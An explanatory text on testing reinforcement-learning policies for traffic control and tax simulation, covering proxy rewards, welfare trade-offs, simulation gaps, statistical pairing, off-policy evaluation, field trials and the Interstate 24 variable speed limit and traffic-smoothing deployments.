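Training produces a policy that scores well on one reward, in one simulator, with one set of random numbers. That score might come from peculiarities of the reward, simulator or random numbers instead of from a better way to run a junction or a tax system. It makes sense to start with tests that need only a computer, so that a bad policy can be rejected before it affects people.

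### Whether a high reward means good outcomes

A reward usually stands in for something harder to measure, and a learned policy can increase the reward while the real outcome gets worse, which is called *proxy failure*. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a clear example from simulated traffic. Cars join a motorway from a slip road, and the learned policy drives some of them. The designer wants short journeys but rewards the average speed of all the cars. The policy permanently stops a car on the slip road. Traffic on the motorway no longer slows down to let cars in, so average speed rises, but the drivers behind the stopped car never arrive. An average over completed journeys would also leave out these drivers.

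A signal controller can do something similar, but less visibly. Suppose a main road carries 900 vehicles an hour and a side street carries 30.

| | Main-road wait | Side-street wait | Average queue, both roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present signals | 20 s | 40 s | 5.3 vehicles |
| Learned policy | 12 s | 240 s | 5.0 vehicles |

The average queue on each road is the number of vehicles that arrive per second multiplied by their average wait. The learned policy shortens the total queue and reduces the average wait over all 930 drivers from about 21 seconds to 19, but drivers on the side street now wait four minutes.

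To detect this, a tester has to calculate outcomes that the reward leaves out. Islam and Li report the 99th-percentile wait, which only 1% of vehicles exceed. The side street carries 3% of the traffic here, so that measure would reveal the four-minute waits. If the street carried 5 vehicles an hour, they would be about half a percent of the total and the measure could miss them, so it is safer to calculate a separate figure for each road.

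Long waits can also be dangerous in ways that a simulator may not reproduce, because simulated drivers usually obey the signal however long it stays red. Riehl and colleagues note that real drivers often see very long waits as unfair, which leads to red-light violations and accidents.

Even the definition of delay can favour one road over another. *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which simulates seven junctions on North Avenue in Atlanta, excludes delay from earlier junctions. Otherwise a main-road driver who had already lost 90 seconds at those junctions would count for more than a side-street driver who had just arrived.

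Training on a proxy can work better than training on the measure used to judge the result. *LightSim* (2026) compared six rewards. Training on pressure produced a queue score of −16,762, while training on queue length produced a worse score, −25,099, and training on throughput produced −41,435. A designer can reasonably train on one measure and judge the result on another, provided that the second is something people experience.

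### Whether the result survives another welfare function

A learned policy may improve real outcomes but rank first only because of how the designer combined those outcomes. One check is to optimise for several welfare functions and report what each group gets. The table shows this check for learned policies A, B and C at the earlier junction, treating the scores as minutes saved per week compared with the present signals.

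| Group | Average (selects A) | Nash welfare (selects B) | Worst-off rule (selects C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Bus passengers | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Pedestrians | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Bus passengers save 4 or 5 minutes whichever welfare function the city picks, so it is fairly safe to claim that they benefit. Pedestrians save 1 to 4 minutes depending on that choice, so a promise of 4 minutes would reflect the city's value judgement more than the technology.

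The city can also score one candidate under every welfare function. B reaches 93% of the best available average, 100% of the best Nash welfare and 75% of the best result under the worst-off rule. A city that has promised to protect whichever group does worst would want to know that last figure before choosing B.

All the numbers in such a table are estimates. Hayes and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning often produces noisy or biased estimates of returns, so a decision-maker may choose the wrong learned policy and misjudge how well it performs. When several candidates have similar estimates, the highest is probably due partly to luck. The tester should run that policy again with new random numbers and report the second result.

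### What hypervolume leaves out

Researchers often summarise a set of learned policies in one number, the *hypervolume*. They plot each policy as a point on a graph with one axis for each objective or group, then pick a reference point that is worse than all the policies. The hypervolume is the area (or volume, with more than two axes) of the outcomes that are better than the reference point and that at least one policy matches or beats.

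Suppose there are two groups, the reference point is (0, 0), and the learned policies give (10, 1), (5, 5) and (1, 10). The hypervolume is 35, and the compromise (5, 5) accounts for 16 of it. Adding a learned policy that gives the first group 40 and the second 0.9 increases the hypervolume by 27, although few officials would want that option. Hayes and colleagues also object that an extreme option can add a lot of hypervolume while a useful one near existing options adds very little.

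The reference point is also arbitrary, and moving it can reverse a comparison. With the reference point at (0, 0), the compromise alone has a hypervolume of 25 and the two extremes together have 19. With it at (−10, −10), the compromise has 225 and the extremes have 319.

Biswas and colleagues sensibly use hypervolume to check that training on their climate model has stabilized. They note that the values look very large, partly because world output is a large number. For anyone interested in equity, the more serious limit is that both axes are global measures, so the hypervolume would be the same however the regions divided the cost.

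Hayes and colleagues recommend measures based on what users would get from the set. *Expected utility* is the best score available in the set, averaged over a range of plausible welfare functions. *Maximal utility loss* is the largest drop in the best available score, under any of those functions, from having only this set to choose from. With the three welfare functions in the table, dropping C lowers the best score under the worst-off rule by 1 point, while dropping A lowers the best score under any of the three by at most a third of a point. These measures are easier to interpret than hypervolume, but they can't replace a row for each group, since drivers lose 4 points when A is dropped.

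### Changing the demand

The *simulation gap* is the difference between how a simulator behaves and how the world behaves. Nobody can measure all of it in advance, but a tester can change the simulator and see whether the learned policy still works.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026) tested signal controllers by changing where the traffic was going. They simulated a four-way junction with a left-turn and a straight-ahead movement from each direction, eight in all. They trained one controller on a single demand pattern, A, and another on patterns A, B and C, and kept patterns D, E and F for testing. They measured the difference between two patterns with a score that is 0 when the patterns are identical and rises towards 1 as they differ more.

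The learned controllers were compared with *actuated* control, in which detectors extend or end each green light according to fixed rules. The timings for actuated control were optimised separately for each test pattern, while the learned controllers were tested on traffic that was unfamiliar to them.

| Test pattern | Difference from A | Trained on A only | Trained on A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
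| A | 0 | 11–30% less delay, all movements | 11–32% less delay, all movements |
| E | 0.216 | Less delay on most movements | Less delay on most movements |
| D | 0.603 | More delay on both eastbound movements | Less delay on most movements, slightly more on two quiet left turns |

Training on three patterns barely reduced performance on pattern A and greatly improved it on pattern D. Part of the reason may be that the training included pattern B, which differs from D by only 0.349, whereas A differs from D by 0.603.

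Kwesiga and colleagues' results include exceptions to the claim in their abstract that this controller consistently outperformed actuated control. The two left turns that got worse under pattern D carried 60 vehicles an hour each. The reward is based on total delay, so movements with few drivers have little effect on it. More varied training can't correct this, because the controller is doing what it is rewarded for.

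The study also tested only demand between 50% and 105% of the junction's capacity, because minimum green times largely determine the signal timing in light traffic and every green runs to its maximum when the junction is overloaded. A city couldn't apply the 11–32% to a whole day without knowing how many hours have demand in the tested range.

### Calibration, stress tests and strong baselines

*Calibrating* a simulator means adjusting its settings until its output matches measurements. Kwesiga and colleagues used an invented junction and left the simulated drivers at the software's default settings, so their percentages are more useful as evidence about robustness than as a forecast for any real street.

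Calibration reduces the simulation gap without removing it. Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Signal*, trained controllers in one simulator and tested them in another that stood in for the real world. They used ten networks based on five real places. After calibration, average travel times in the two simulators differed by 0.3 to 19 seconds. These differences can be large relative to the travel time. At one junction in Cologne, the same controller produced an average of 42 seconds in one simulator and 55 in the other, a difference of almost a third. That error is as large as the biggest improvement Kwesiga and colleagues found. Some of it may cancel when two controllers run in the same simulator, but a tester should check this.

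A traffic simulator can match average travel time and still be wrong about groups that contribute little to the average, so calibration needs measurements from each group. A tax model that closely matches past incomes is still subject to the Lucas critique, because people may change their behavior when the tax policy changes.

A *stress test* makes conditions worse on purpose. Al Rafi and colleagues tested one kind of problem at a time:

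- What the controller could detect. They added noise, shortened the detection range to as little as 10 metres, and made detectors fail, first separately and then all together.
- How quickly the signals obeyed. Many real signals show a countdown before they change, so they delayed each requested change by 20 to 60 seconds.
- Which changes the signals allowed. Real signal programs forbid many sequences that a simulator permits.
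- How people drove. They used slower acceleration and longer gaps, as in rain or snow.

Delayed signal changes did the most damage. A controller that requests a green for a long queue may get it a minute later, when the queue has moved elsewhere. Controllers that predicted the traffic at the moment of the change recovered most of the loss, even when the real delay was longer than assumed. Forbidden sequences did much less damage, most of which could also be corrected. Problems with detection and driving conditions were harder to fix reliably. A correction that helped on one network sometimes made things worse on another, and when detectors failed, even the best correction could be worse than none.

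Detector failure is common. Al Rafi and colleagues cite a seven-month study of 2,263 motorway detectors in which a quarter reported no data. In their tests, a failed detector always reads zero, so the controller treats a full lane as empty. Of the detection problems they tested, detector failure had the smallest typical effect on average travel time, but an average can hide one lane of drivers whom the controller has stopped serving.

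The researchers also trained each controller on ordinary traffic measures, then scored it on a mixture that stressed emissions, safety or fairness. It always did worse than a controller trained on the new objective, although that controller also had the advantage of training in the test simulator. The benchmark leaves out pedestrians and never combines problems of different kinds, though a snowstorm could easily slow drivers and block detectors at once.

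Adding bad conditions to the training doesn't always help. In *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2026), every controller improved steadily on a simulated grid without traffic incidents. When the training included incidents, two of the learned controllers got worse as training continued. A comparable test in climate work would vary how strongly temperature responds to emissions. Biswas and colleagues suggest training on several versions of their climate model that differ in this response as a next step.

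How much a learned policy appears to improve traffic depends on the baseline. Suppose drivers wait 60 seconds under an old fixed timing plan, 45 under well-tuned actuated signals and 40 under a learned policy. The learned policy cuts waiting by 33% compared with the fixed plan, but by 11% compared with the actuated signals. In *LightSim*, a pressure-based controller with a five-second minimum green scored worse than fixed timing, so beating that controller would prove little. Well-designed simple rules can be harder to beat. *Generalized Phase Pressure Control Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2025) describes a rule that needs no training and came close to some learned controllers, or beat them, on networks from Jinan and Hangzhou. Engineers can also read such a rule, so a city would need a good reason to install a neural network instead.

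### Whether the difference is larger than chance

Al Rafi and colleagues ran thousands of tests, but all of them used the same random seed. A *seed* is the number that starts a simulator's random number generator and determines every draw that follows. With a single seed, nobody can tell how much of a difference between two controllers is due to that particular set of draws.

Running more seeds takes more computing, which is a problem when each run trains a whole economy. In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) tested a way to learn more from the same number of runs. The experiment used the TaxAI simulator with 100 households to compare a learned tax policy with one that could also pay everyone a basic income. Sharma trained both versions on each of 22 seeds, for a total of 44 runs per government objective.

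Suppose three seeds give wealth Gini coefficients of 0.70, 0.50 and 0.60 without a basic income, and 0.66, 0.47 and 0.55 with one. Anyone who treats these as six unrelated runs sees a fall of 0.04 in the average, which is small next to the differences of 0.20 between seeds. But within each seed the coefficient fell by 0.04, 0.03 or 0.05, which is much more consistent. Pairing uses these differences within seeds. With $n$ seeds, the variance of the estimated effect is

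$$\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_0^2-2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_0}{n},$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ are the spreads of the outcome with and without the basic income, and ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes across seeds. Independent runs lack the last term in the numerator. Pairing therefore helps when ρ is positive, makes no difference when ρ is zero and does harm when ρ is negative.

In Sharma's runs, the correlation was between 0.68 and 0.96 for wealth inequality and above 0.9 for output. The table gives his 95% confidence intervals when the government aimed for both high output and low inequality.

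| Effect of adding a basic income | Estimate | Paired interval | Independent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth Gini | −0.039 | −0.052 to −0.027 | −0.097 to 0.018 |
| Income Gini | −0.022 | −0.044 to −0.000 | −0.077 to 0.033 |
| Output per person (100,000s) | −0.9 | −3.1 to 1.3 | −23.1 to 21.2 |
| Tax as a share of output | 0.045 | 0.008 to 0.081 | −0.058 to 0.147 |

Pairing turned an unclear result for wealth inequality into a clear one. Getting an equally narrow interval without pairing would have taken about 21 times as many runs. The result for income inequality is much weaker, because its interval only just excludes zero. Sharma also writes that income inequality fell when the government aimed only to reduce inequality, but the estimate for that case is slightly positive and its interval includes zero. Three objectives and four outcomes gave twelve chances to find an effect, so a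 borderline result deserves some suspicion.

Sharma suggests that the seed largely determines which of a few tax systems the learning settles into, and that adding a basic income only adjusts that system locally. If so, pairing should work less well for changes large enough to push the learning into a different system. Pairing also requires the seed to control the same events in both runs. In a traffic test, the same cars should arrive at the same times under both controllers. If one controller uses extra random numbers while choosing its actions, the arrivals may differ between runs, so giving arrivals their own random number generator is safer.

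Differences between seeds also matter because a government would adopt one learned policy, not the average of 22. Paired training runs can show that a method tends to reduce inequality, but the policy that officials intend to use still needs its own tests over many simulated futures. A narrow interval applies only to the simulator, so running more seeds can't reveal that the simulated households save too much.

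### What past records can show

A city usually has years of records from its existing signals. *Off-policy evaluation* uses records made under an old decision rule to estimate how a new one would have performed. The basic method gives each record a weight, which is large when the new rule would have been more likely than the old one to make the recorded decisions:

$$\hat J=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)}\right)G_i$$

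There are $n$ records of $H$ steps each, and $G_i$ is the return in record $i$. The fraction compares the probabilities that the new and old rules give to the recorded action $a_t^i$ in state $s_t^i$.

Suppose the old rule chose between two actions by tossing a coin and the new rule always picks one. Each decision in a record that matches the new rule doubles that record's weight, and a single mismatch makes the weight zero. Rawat works through 12 simulated records, each with four decisions about when to replace an engine. Only one record matches throughout, so it has a weight of 16 and alone determines the estimate. That estimate is 2.97, while the true value is 2.05.

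Longer records make this much worse. If the decisions match half the time, only about one 20-step record in a million matches at every step. A signal controller that decides every ten seconds takes 20 steps in just over three minutes, so one junction would produce a matching record every six or seven years. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the number of records needed can double with each extra step, even for a common variant of the method that divides by the total weight.

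Other methods need fewer records but rely on more assumptions. An analyst can fit a model to the records and use it to calculate the new rule's return, but errors in the model then create another simulation gap. A *doubly robust* estimate combines a model with the weights and stays reliable on average if either is right. If the current state contains everything relevant about the past, the analyst can weight individual states instead of whole histories. A junction's queue lengths alone probably don't meet that condition, because they omit how long each person has waited.

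Even good records can fail to show whether a policy would help. Rawat describes a study of a phone app that had suggested physical activity to 37 people, at random, up to five times a day for six weeks. From the records, the analysts estimated that sending suggestions only at home or work would add about 55 steps in the half-hour after each decision point, compared with sending none, but the confidence interval included zero.

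Most traffic records are less suitable than these. The old rule must sometimes have taken the actions the new one would take. A fixed timing plan never varies, so the denominator in the formula is zero for every action outside the plan. The records must also include whatever influenced the old decisions. If an operator extended a green light because of a football match and didn't record the match, long green lights will appear to cause long queues.

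Old records have the least data on the groups that the old system served worst. If only three people a night pressed the button at a crossing, the estimate of their wait depends on those three. Old records also can't show how people will behave once they get used to the new rule. For example, drivers may switch to a road that has become faster.

### What a field trial can settle

A trial on a real road includes the actual drivers, detectors and weather, so it can show whether a learned policy reduces delay there. For a single junction, the usual design is to alternate between the old and new controllers in random order, for example by day, and to compare the same days of the week. This is similar to running both controllers with the same random seeds in simulation, except that the weather won't be the same for both. The city should decide before the trial which outcomes it will report for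 each group, so that it can't pick the most flattering average afterwards.

Rare outcomes take much longer to measure. If a junction has ten crashes a year and the new controller would cut them to eight, a trial would need about 35 years of data under each controller to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, or one year at 70 junctions split between the two. This matters when reading the Interstate 24 crash figures. Trials also cannot settle how many minutes of drivers' time a pedestrian's safety is worth, or compare two global emissions paths, since only one can happen.

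*Spillovers* between groups complicate even a simple trial. The usual comparison assumes that treating one person or place doesn't change the outcome for another. Rawat lists this "no interference" assumption for a trial of depression treatments, where it is plausible, but it rarely holds on roads. Suppose two neighbouring streets each have 100 hours of delay a day, and a new controller on the first moves 10 of its hours onto the second. Comparing the two streets then shows 90 hours against 110, an apparent benefit of 20 hours, although total delay hasn't changed.

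A city can reduce this problem by switching whole districts at once, leaving a buffer between them and measuring delay on the streets just outside. But it has far fewer districts than junctions, so chance differences between districts matter more. A trial that switches daily gives many comparisons, but it may miss the diverted traffic that residents eventually complain about, because drivers need weeks to find new routes.

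Tax trials have the same weakness. In 2017 and 2018, Finland paid a basic income to 2,000 randomly selected unemployed people. The experiment could show how those people responded, but not what would happen to wages, prices and tax rates if everyone received it.

The Finnish participants couldn't refuse, because Parliament had made participation compulsory by law. This kept volunteers from skewing the results, but it meant that legislators gave consent instead of the people in the trial. Traffic trials also have to run without individual consent, since nobody can ask every driver at a junction. Road authorities routinely change signal timings without asking, so it seems reasonable to let them authorise a trial that stays within ordinary safety limits. If the trial is likely to send traffic onto roads that another authority runs, that authority should have to agree as well.

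This reasoning doesn't cover a trial that deliberately makes one group worse off or exposes it to more risk, for example by shortening pedestrians' crossing time. A road authority can accept a longer delay on behalf of its drivers, but the people most at risk from a shorter crossing time include children and older people who have no realistic alternative route. If their representatives object, the city should test the change in simulation or on a closed site, or leave it out of the trial.

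## Running a learned policy on public roads

Interstate 24 carries more than 160,000 vehicles a day south-east of Nashville, and its morning traffic often moves in stop-and-go waves. A driver who meets the back of a queue at 70 mph may not have time to brake. In June 2023 the Tennessee Department of Transportation began showing variable speed limits on gantries above the road, so that drivers would slow down before reaching the queue. Fixed rules set the limits until 8 March 2024, when a learned policy replaced them, the first of its kind on a real motorway.

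### How the system sets a speed limit

The 17-mile stretch has 34 gantries westbound and 33 eastbound, about half a mile apart. Every 30 seconds, the controller for each gantry sets a speed limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph for all lanes. Zhang and colleagues, who built the system, give each controller the speed and density of traffic at two nearby radar sensors. The controllers run in order, starting with the one furthest along the road, so each also receives the speed limit at the next gantry ahead. All 67 share one neural network, so they respond in the same way to the same readings.

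The reward is a weighted sum of three terms:

$$r = w_a\, r_{\text{adaptability}} + w_s\, r_{\text{safety}} + w_m\, r_{\text{mobility}}$$

The reward's adaptability term penalises a high speed limit in congested traffic. Its safety term favours limits that step down smoothly towards the back of a queue, and its mobility term favours high limits when traffic allows them. As Zhang and colleagues describe them, all three terms score the speed limits shown on the signs, so the reward doesn't count crashes or minutes of delay. Crashes would be hard to learn from directly because they are rare.

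### From the simulator to the road

The team trained the policy on a simulated seven-mile stretch with eight controllers upstream of a busy slip road. In each two-hour run, heavy traffic built up a queue during the first hour, then traffic halved for the second, which let the queue clear. The team assumed that only 5% of drivers would obey the signs, although drivers stuck behind them have to slow down too.

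The team then moved to the real road in stages:

1. They tested the learned policy on a simulated 17-mile road with 34 controllers, using several traffic patterns and different shares of obedient drivers.
2. They added rules that restrict or correct its choices.
3. They ran it on live sensor data without letting it control the signs, and revised the rules until its behaviour was satisfactory.
4. They connected it to the signs.

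In the third stage, drivers still see the speed limits set under the old rules, so this stage can reveal strange choices of speed limit but not how drivers would react to them. Later versions went through about a month of similar testing, then a checklist of responses with the traffic centre's software. The team had put 16 software releases through this process by December 2024, and the system was still running when they published their results in March 2025.

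An earlier paper, *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), measured part of the simulation gap by comparing sensor readings from ten simulation runs with readings from ten real rush hours. The simulated readings differed more from the real ones than the real ones differed from day to day. The paper calls the learned policy robust to this gap because its choices rarely needed correction on the road. But that shows only that the choices usually complied with the correction rules, not that they helped drivers.

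### Removing forbidden choices

The US national manual for road signs forbids the speed limit from dropping by more than 10 mph between neighbouring gantries that are slowing traffic down. The safety term encourages the learned policy to follow this rule, but a reward can only penalize violations, not rule them out. Suppose a forbidden step loses 5 points and the higher speed limit earns 6. The learned policy will take the step. Raising the penalty to 7 prevents this unless the gain rises to 8. A huge penalty might make the other terms negligible, and imperfect training could still leave some violations.

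Zhang and colleagues instead use a *constraint*, a condition that the system must meet whatever the reward. They enforce it by *action masking*, which removes the forbidden options before the controller chooses. If $a^{i-1}$ is the speed limit at the next gantry ahead, gantry $i$ can choose only from

$$a^i \le a^{i-1} + 10.$$

The neural network assigns a probability to each speed limit. If the next gantry ahead shows 40 mph, the mask sets the probabilities of 60 and 70 mph to zero, and the remaining probabilities are scaled up to total 100%.

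| Speed limit | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before masking | 5% | 10% | 25% | 40% | 20% |
| After masking | 12.5% | 25% | 62.5% | 0% | 0% |

The step-down rule influences training through a weight, because the mask that guarantees compliance with the rule operates only in testing and on the road.

Three further rules come from the traffic centre and local requirements. They work as *overrides*, which replace a choice after the controller has made it:

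- **Speed matching.** The speed limit must stay close to the actual speed of traffic. If the controller picks 30 mph while traffic is moving at 44, the override rounds 44 up to 50. If the next gantry ahead shows 30, the step-down rule reduces this to 40.
- **Local maximum.** Some stretches have a maximum of 55 or 65 mph, and operators can set their own maximum during roadworks.
- **No isolated peaks.** A single gantry can't show a higher speed limit than both its neighbours. In the sequence 30, 60, 50, the override changes the 60 to 50.

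The traffic centre wanted speed matching so that it could easily explain the speed limits to motorists. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out more unusual ways of breaking up traffic waves. A Dutch system based on traffic-wave theory resolved nearly 80% of the waves when it was active. Drivers on Interstate 24 may therefore be worse off with speed matching, but Zhang and colleagues don't estimate by how much.

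### Choosing between a constraint and a weight

An objective with constraints has the general form

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

subject to

$$a_t\in A(s_t)\ \text{ at every step},\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_{k,t}\right]\le d_k\ \text{ for each group } k.$$

$A(s_t)$ is the set of actions allowed in the current state. $c_{k,t}$ is a burden on group $k$, such as time spent waiting, and $d_k$ is the maximum total burden allowed for that group. The Interstate 24 system constrains only actions. A mask can guarantee that kind of constraint because the controller's choice is available before the sign changes. Pedestr
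ian waiting times aren't available in advance, so a constraint on outcomes is only as reliable as the training and the simulator.

A common way to train with an outcome constraint is to add a weighted penalty for the outcome being limited, such as the average wait. The weight is raised while the wait is above the limit and lowered when it is below. The official then chooses a number with a clear meaning, such as an average wait of 60 seconds, and the training finds the weight.

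Constraints can also produce compromises that weighted sums cannot. When two groups could get (10, 1), (5, 5) or (1, 10), no weighted sum selects (5, 5). If the city requires at least 4 for each group every day, (5, 5) is the only option left.

The trade-off between groups remains but is harder to see. At the junction with learned policies A, B and C, A has the highest plain average but gives pedestrians a score of only 1. Requiring at least 3 for pedestrians changes the choice to B, and requiring 4 changes it to C. An official who sets the minimum at 4 instead of 3 accepts a combined loss of 3 points for drivers and bus passengers in exchange for 1 more point for pedestrians, perhaps without realizing it.

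A claim should be a constraint if no gain to other people could justify overriding it. A slow walker's claim to enough time to cross safely is one example. Constraints also suit rules the operator has no authority to trade away, such as the 10 mph step. Weights are usually better for balancing delays between two groups of drivers, because each group can lose a little at a time and most people would accept some trade-off.

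Many claims need both a hard limit and a term in the reward. A maximum red of 120 seconds protects pedestrians from very long waits, but the reward also has to count their waiting time if the controller is to learn to serve them sooner, such as after 40 seconds.

Too many constraints can make the problem impossible to solve. If a junction has four phases that each need 25 seconds, each phase waits 75 seconds for the other three, so a maximum red of 60 seconds can't be met. Someone then has to decide which constraint to relax. Every group has a reason to ask for a constraint, because a constraint keeps its claim from being traded off. If a city grants them freely, the groups without one may bear all the remaining burden.

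### How often the learned policy was in control

Zhang and colleagues report that the learned policy makes up to 98% of decisions without an override, depending on which gantries and hours are included. The table covers the first six months.

| Decisions without an override | All gantries | Gantries with a 70 mph maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Westbound, all day | 81.3% | 98.4% |
| Westbound, peak hours | 78.4% | 93.0% |
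| Eastbound, all day | 87.4% | 97.6% |
| Eastbound, peak hours | 84.4% | 86.5% |

Gantries with a maximum below 70 trigger an override whenever traffic flows freely, because the shared network still picks 70. Excluding them is reasonable when judging how well the learned policy handles traffic, but the all-day figures also include many quiet hours, when 70 is the obvious choice. The peak figures are a better measure of how the policy handles difficult decisions, and in the eastbound peak about one decision in seven needed correction. None of these figures measures how often the mask removed the policy's first choice, because decisions made after masking are counted as the policy's own.

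### Warnings and response times

The best evidence for the learned policy is a direct comparison with the old rules. On 15 weekday mornings in June 2024, the team ran both on the same radar readings, but only the learned policy controlled the signs. They used cameras along about four miles of road to reconstruct how fast a driver would have travelled in each lane. If a driver's speed would have fallen below 30 mph before the next gantry, the sign should have shown 30.

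The learned policy gave this warning in 88.6% of cases and the old rules in 74.4%, so the reported 14% improvement is in percentage points. False warnings were about equally rare, at 1.6% and 1.7% of all warnings. The comparison is fairly convincing because it used the same traffic for both methods, but it covers only seven westbound gantries in the morning.

The choice of sensor strongly affected the success rate. When the team judged the learned policy with the same radar data it used to make decisions, its success rate appeared to be 98%. An operator that checks a controller only against the controller's own sensors could easily overestimate how well it works. Giving the learned policy the more detailed camera data raised its success rate to 94%, so better sensors might help drivers about as much as further training.

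To measure response times, the team hand-labelled 546 unexpected traffic jams from the first half of 2024. The learned policy responded in less than a minute on average, compared with 2.15 minutes for the old rules, a reduction of about 75%. The traffic centre's own records of such jams began, on average, more than nine minutes after the jams started. Some staff now treat an unexpected drop in the speed limits as a sign of an incident and check the nearby cameras.

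### Whether the signs reduced crashes

The reported falls of 26% in crashes and 50% in secondary crashes (those that follow an earlier crash) come from a different comparison. Zhang and colleagues compared the year before variable speed limits were introduced in June 2023 with the year after. The old rules controlled the signs for most of that second year, and the learned policy took over only for the last three and a half months, so the figures can't show that reinforcement learning prevented more crashes than the old rules.

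The team counted the signs as active when they showed a speed below the maximum limit. For the earlier year, it ran the algorithm on old sensor data to work out when the signs would have been active. The total in the table is the sum of the two rows above it.

| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs active | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Signs inactive | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
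| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

Total crashes barely changed, while traffic grew by 6.6%. The paper doesn't show the calculation behind its 26% figure, but the figure equals the gap between the 14% fall and the 12% rise. That calculation would assume that, without the signs, crashes in slow traffic would have risen as fast as crashes in free-flowing traffic. They might not have, because the two kinds of crash happen at different times of day and often for different reasons.

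The drop in crashes could also be due to chance. The monthly rates with active signs imply about 221 crashes in the first year and 190 in the second. If crashes happen independently, chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in eight. The fall in secondary crashes, from about 86 to 43, is too large for chance alone, but something else on the road may have changed. For example, the corridor project includes signs that close lanes after incidents, which could also prevent secondary crashes.

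The signs may still make the road safer. The 2024 paper cites a Belgian study that found 18% fewer injury crashes after the introduction of variable speed limits, which did not use reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues call their own crash results preliminary and expect them to change as more data arrive.

### Who is missing from the results

In simulation, traffic moved better under the learned policy than under the old rules, but the road study doesn't report drivers' travel times to Nashville. It counts crashes but doesn't separate minor ones from those that injured or killed someone.

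The study compares drivers only by lane. Their chances of a correct warning were almost equal across lanes, between 88.1% and 89.7%. The study gives no separate figures for lorry drivers, who need more distance to stop, or for motorcyclists, who are more exposed in a crash. It also gives none for drivers who obey the signs, who may face faster traffic from behind if they slow down for a 40 mph sign that most people ignore.

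The speed limits can also affect people away from the motorway. After a major crash, the corridor's managers change signal timings on nearby main roads to handle diverted traffic, so pedestrians and residents there have an interest in how well the speed limits work. Neither the reward nor the results include effects on them.

### One car that helps the drivers behind it

In November 2022, Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues tested another way of smoothing traffic on the same road by putting learned controllers in 100 Nissan Rogues (*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, 2024). When a human driver brakes sharply, the next driver often brakes harder, and the wave of braking grows as it travels backwards. A controlled car leaves a larger gap and slows gently, so the cars behind it may not have to stop. Its occupants lose some speed, and many of the benefits go to people in other cars.

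The choice of whose fuel to count mattered in training. In the first two versions, the reward counted only the controlled car's fuel. Simulated cars opened huge gaps and sometimes crashed to avoid further penalties. Even when the controlled car saved fuel, traffic as a whole didn't. The third version counted the fuel of the controlled car and the 24 human-driven cars behind it. Fuel economy improved by 20% across the traffic and 27% for the controlled car, and the crashes stopped. The team also lengthened the training horizon and gave the controller more information, so the new reward may not explain all of the improvement.

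The version on the road used the reward

$$r_t = 1-c_1a_t^2-c_2\left(v_t-v_t^{\text{target}}\right)^2-\frac{c_3}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}E_t^i-c_4P_t.$$

Here $a_t$ is the controlled car's acceleration, $v_t$ is its speed, and $E_t^i$ is the fuel vehicle $i$ is using. $P_t$ is 1 when the gap ahead is too small or too large, and 0 otherwise. With 25 vehicles in the sum, the controlled car accounts for only 4% of the fuel term. The penalty for acceleration separately accounts for its occupants' comfort.

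Saving fuel can also delay people. In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues simulated traffic in which 4% of cars had a similar controller. On a recorded drive with many waves, fuel economy improved by about 15%, but 5% fewer vehicles got through. They used a computer search over many combinations to choose the reward's weights, which affect this trade-off.

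Jang and colleagues saw a more extreme version of this problem in simulated free-flowing traffic, where one controller saved fuel by slowing traffic by more than a quarter. They therefore used it only below 60 mph and a different controller above that speed. After feedback from test drivers, they also limited the requested speed to between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's recent average, and always between 20 and 73 mph. The car's factory-fitted cruise control still handled the driving and its built-in safety functions.

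Reinforcement learning was only part of the system. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* explains that a central planner sent target speeds to the cars over the mobile network, and that some of the in-car controllers used other methods. The connection to the planner caused much of the trouble during the test week:

- **Monday:** More than 80 cars used ordinary cruise control and five used the learned controller. The planner sent only default values, and some requested speeds jumped to 59 mph when a car had stopped.
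- **Tuesday:** Bad weather cancelled the main test.
- **Wednesday:** More than 80 cars used the learned controller, but the planner's server was offline for about ten minutes.
- **Thursday:** The server responded slowly or not at all.
- **Friday:** All 100 cars used the learned controller, and the team recorded no problems.

The team couldn't observe the same mornings without the controlled cars, and traffic varied too much for a simple comparison between days, so they compared vehicles at different distances behind a controlled car. Vehicles closer behind varied less in speed and used less fuel on average, which is consistent with the controlled cars smoothing traffic.

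However, the vehicles closer behind were also slower, and the study measured fuel use at each moment instead of per mile. A slower car can burn less fuel each second and still use more over the journey. Cars that follow closely are also usually in denser traffic, so the controlled car may not have caused the difference. Jang and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary and say further analysis could change them.

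The 170 volunteers who trained as drivers had agreed to take part, but the drivers behind them had not. The reward included those other drivers' fuel use but did not directly include their time, so making one of them late for work would not have affected it.

### Learned signals on real streets

Few cities seem to use learned traffic signals, despite the many simulations of them. *Traffic-R1* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that working signal systems still depend on fixed rules and a lot of human supervision. It also describes one exception, a small language model that now manages signals for more than 55,000 drivers a day.

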